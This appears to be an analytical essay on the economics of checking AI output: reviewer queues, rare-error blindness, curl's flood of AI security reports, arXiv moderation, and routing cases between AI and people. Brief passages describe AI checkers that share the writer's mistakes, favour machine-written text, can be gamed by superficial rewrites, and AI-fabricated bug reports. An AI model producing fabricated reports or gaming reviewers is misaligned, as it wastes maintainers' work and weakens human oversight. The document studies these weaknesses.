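An 8% increase, from 11 items an hour to 11.9, makes the delay ten times longer. A busy reviewer has almost no spare time to catch up after a few slow cases or a sudden rush. The delay would be shorter if items arrived evenly and took equally long to check.

A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average wait from ten hours to about seven minutes, but both would be idle half the time. An organisation that wants quick pre-release checks therefore has to pay for reviewers who are sometimes waiting for work. If it tries to keep them fully occupied, the checks will cause long delays.

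### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly with *visual search*, which means looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same pattern among airport baggage screeners and people who screen for breast and cervical cancer.

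There seem to be two reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. After many images with no target, they give up each search sooner and become more reluctant to call something a target. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that they therefore find fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

Some targets are far rarer than 1%. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs report that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer and fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it. They analysed millions of searches and found that people were especially likely to miss the rarest items.

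Reading a paragraph for a false sentence is different from searching an image, so these rates may not carry over exactly. If they did, a person who read all million outputs would miss about 3,000 of the 10,000 errors. A reviewer who read only the flagged outputs would encounter an error in every six or seven and might miss 15% of those errors, or 1,350, which brings the total to 2,350 with the 1,000 that the screen missed. Screening first would then let fewer errors through than reading everything, with about 6% of the work.

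The errors that pass the screen are much harder to find. Only about one in 940 of the released outputs is false, so anyone who checks a sample will spend nearly all their time reading true statements.

### Whether planted errors help

Adding known errors to the queue tests reviewers and may also keep them alert. To raise the error rate from 1% to 10%, an organisation would need to add about 100 false outputs to every 1,000 real ones, which is 10% more work. A reviewer near capacity at 11 items an hour would then receive 12.1, more than they could check, and the queue would grow without limit.

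Planting errors in short bursts may take less effort. Wolfe's group reported in 2007 that brief retraining periods, with frequent targets and full feedback, helped people keep a better standard for identifying targets when they became rare again. Planted errors probably help partly by making reviewers more willing to call anything an error, which would also produce more false alarms. They help less if they don't resemble real errors, because reviewers may learn to spot only the planted ones.

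Changing the question may also work. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* asked people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when the target was absent. This greatly reduced the effect of rarity without any training. An editor could ask "which sentence here is most likely to be wrong?" instead of "is anything wrong?", though the experiments did not test this on text.

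### Bug reports to curl

The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software runs on many billions of devices, has unusually good records of how much work it takes to check AI output. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four security reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its team of seven needed from hours to several days to assess each report, usually with several people involved.

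By October 2026, AI had played some part in every report curl received. At one point that month, about ten reports arrived each day, roughly 20 times the earlier rate. Stenberg spent most of a week sorting them out, according to his *Daniel's week* for October 24.

In 2025, the trouble was reports that AI systems had made up. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. Most reports now describe real problems, which take longer to assess than nonsense does. Better AI has therefore increased the work of checking, because it produces more claims that deserve a careful look.

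On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers concluded:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the issue backwards, and a maintainer who accepted its suggested fix unread would have given curl the vulnerability the report warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, so the project couldn't ignore them. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed.

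The curl project has tried to change both rates in the queue formula. It now allows each contributor only two open code-change proposals at a time, which lowers the arrival rate. Since 26 October it has also handled reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of past submissions were not serious enough to be kept private under this rule. This matches the check to the stakes, although attackers can read the public reports too.

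A slide in Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes figures from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review. The review cost assumes 30 minutes per finding, which would be optimistic at curl, where a report can take days.

### Code and scientific papers

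Projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing open-source code, receive *pull requests*, proposed changes that a maintainer must accept or reject. In 2025 GitHub introduced an AI reviewer that comments on these proposals, but a person still makes the final decision. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares 689 maintainers whose projects used the AI reviewer with 1,902 whose projects did not.

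After adopting the AI reviewer, which was meant to save them work, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. Faster feedback seems to have attracted more submissions. Submissions from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

When an AI reviewed proposals, maintainers accepted those from people slightly sooner and those from automated accounts later. Most of these accounts follow fixed rules and don't use a language model, so the study is better evidence about AI as a checker than about AI-written code. Maintainers also chose whether to use the AI reviewer, and those who expected more work may have been more eager to adopt it.

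Surveys of reviewers cover AI-written code more directly. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a problem, but only 25.9% called them a major one. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank how they spend their time. Writing feedback ranked lower when the code was AI-written, apparently because checking whether the code worked took priority. Neither result measures hours spent on review.

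Scientific publishing has similar problems. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that these submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. In October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month while it improves its moderation.

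The limit may not help as much as arXiv hopes. Contaldi (2026) found that mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of the increase came from more authors submitting papers, rather than from a few people submitting many. The rise began after companies released AI agents that could work for long periods unaided, but the timing doesn't prove that the agents caused it.

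Editors and moderators can also no longer use a polished abstract as a rough sign of quality, so they have to read further. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that complex writing used to be associated with better papers but is now associated with weaker ones when authors use AI. Journals were already short of reviewers, and *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) mentions an editor who contacts up to 45 people to get enough reviews for a paper.

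### Letting AI do the checking

AI could check AI output, and it is becoming cheap enough to do so. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

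If checking an output cost the same as answering one of those questions, checking a million outputs would cost $300,000 at the first price and $400 at the second. Reviewing the flagged outputs would still cost $195,000 if reviewers earned $40 an hour. Once the screen is nearly free, making it cheaper saves almost nothing, so it is more useful to make it more accurate.

Benchmarks are only a rough guide to prices in practice, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. A company may also want the best model available as its checker, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

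A second AI check could reduce the human work. Suppose another model examines the 58,500 flagged outputs and clears 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real errors. People would then have 18,000 outputs to review, which would take 1,500 hours instead of 4,875, but missed errors would rise from 1,000 to 1,900.

These figures depend on the writing model and the checking model making different mistakes. A checker that catches 90% of 10,000 errors leaves 1,000. If it makes the same mistake as the writing model in half the cases, and catches 90% of the others, it leaves 5,500. Testing the checker on errors that people planted might not reveal this, because the two models may not share those errors.

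A checker that finds nothing may still have missed flaws, as curl's experience shows. In August 2026 Stenberg posted that tools from Anthropic and OpenAI were finding nothing more. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system, sent 29 reports and found six vulnerabilities. AISLE was advertising its product, but Stenberg's posts from the time support the main facts. Anthropic's scanner found five more vulnerabilities in November, though some may have been in code added since August. Using a different checker clearly helped, but the number of flaws that all of them missed is unknown.

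AI reviewers' judgments also vary less than people's. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an analysis which found that 11,000 AI-written reviews of machine learning papers were less varied, more positive and more overconfident than human ones. Xu and colleagues describe research in which authors could raise an AI reviewer's scores by having AI superficially rewrite a paper. Asking five copies of one model for a verdict may therefore add little to asking one.

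Models also tend to prefer machine-written text. Xu and colleagues note that, in hiring, language models consistently favoured CVs written by a model over those written by people. A checker with this preference would pass too many of the outputs it should stop, and might reject a correct human revision.

AI checks can still be worth buying at these prices, but an organisation has to measure what they miss by having people check some of the outputs that the AI passed.

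### Which cases to send to people

Many organisations could let AI settle the easy cases and send the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with fact-checking. They used statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate the probability that each was true. They adjusted the estimates to be *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

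In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen. They could search the web, and correct answers earned them money. The researchers then compared people's accuracy at each level *x* of the estimate with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. People did better than the AI whenever its estimate was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they did worse than if they had followed it.

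The second stage used new participants to test several ways of dividing the work. The times below are averages over all statements, counting zero time for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
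| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having people check everything was slower and less accurate than having them check only the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's estimate in those cases made no detectable difference, because an estimate near 50% contains little information. An organisation worried about anchoring could therefore hide the estimate and lose almost nothing.

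Participants did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. When they reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weigh the AI's estimate properly would have raised it by only 0.1 points.

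GPT-4o is an old model, so the researchers also predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between Sol and people would still send people 13.9% of them, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points over Sol alone. That is about 35 human checks for each extra correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o.

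Some of Sol's answers were wrongly marked as mistakes. The researchers looked at 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer, and in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and the value of human checks is harder to judge.

The experiment is good evidence against having people routinely check everything, at least when they know no more about the subject than these participants did. An expert might well be more accurate than the AI even when the AI is confident. The method also needs calibrated estimates, and calibrating them requires cases with known answers.

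The policy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, the policy accepts it without human review, and one such statement in 20 is false. Under the rule for when to check first, people should check a wider range of cases as the harm from an error grows.

### The cost of holding back good output

Besides costing wages, checking delays correct information. In the screening example, the screen sends 5.5 true outputs to the queue for every false one it catches. If each true output waits ten hours, catching one error adds a total of 55 hours of delay across them. Reviewers will also reject some true outputs by mistake. If they reject 2% of the true ones they see, 990 never reach anyone, nearly as many as the 1,000 false outputs the screen missed.

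These losses are easy to overlook, because a reader who never receives a useful answer doesn't know to complain. They are more visible where people submit their own work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that overloaded maintainers leave contributors waiting for decisions, and Gooding (2026) reports that the flood of submissions to arXiv has delayed good papers. At curl, a report of a serious flaw may wait while maintainers work out that earlier ones are harmless.

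An organisation can estimate how long it is worth holding an output for review. Suppose a false output does $100 of harm that no later correction can undo, and each hour of delay to a true output costs its reader 50 cents. About 15.4% of flagged outputs are false, so a reviewer who catches every error prevents an average of $15.40 of harm per flagged output. Five minutes of the reviewer's time costs $3.30, which leaves about $12. Delay costs an average of 42 cents an hour because the other 84.6% of flagged outputs are true, so review is worth it if the wait is shorter than about 29 hours.

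The check is therefore worth a wait of up to about 28 hours. If the backlog reached three days, the organisation would do better to hire more reviewers or hold back only the most dangerous outputs. If it could do neither, it should release the flagged outputs at once, labelled as unchecked.
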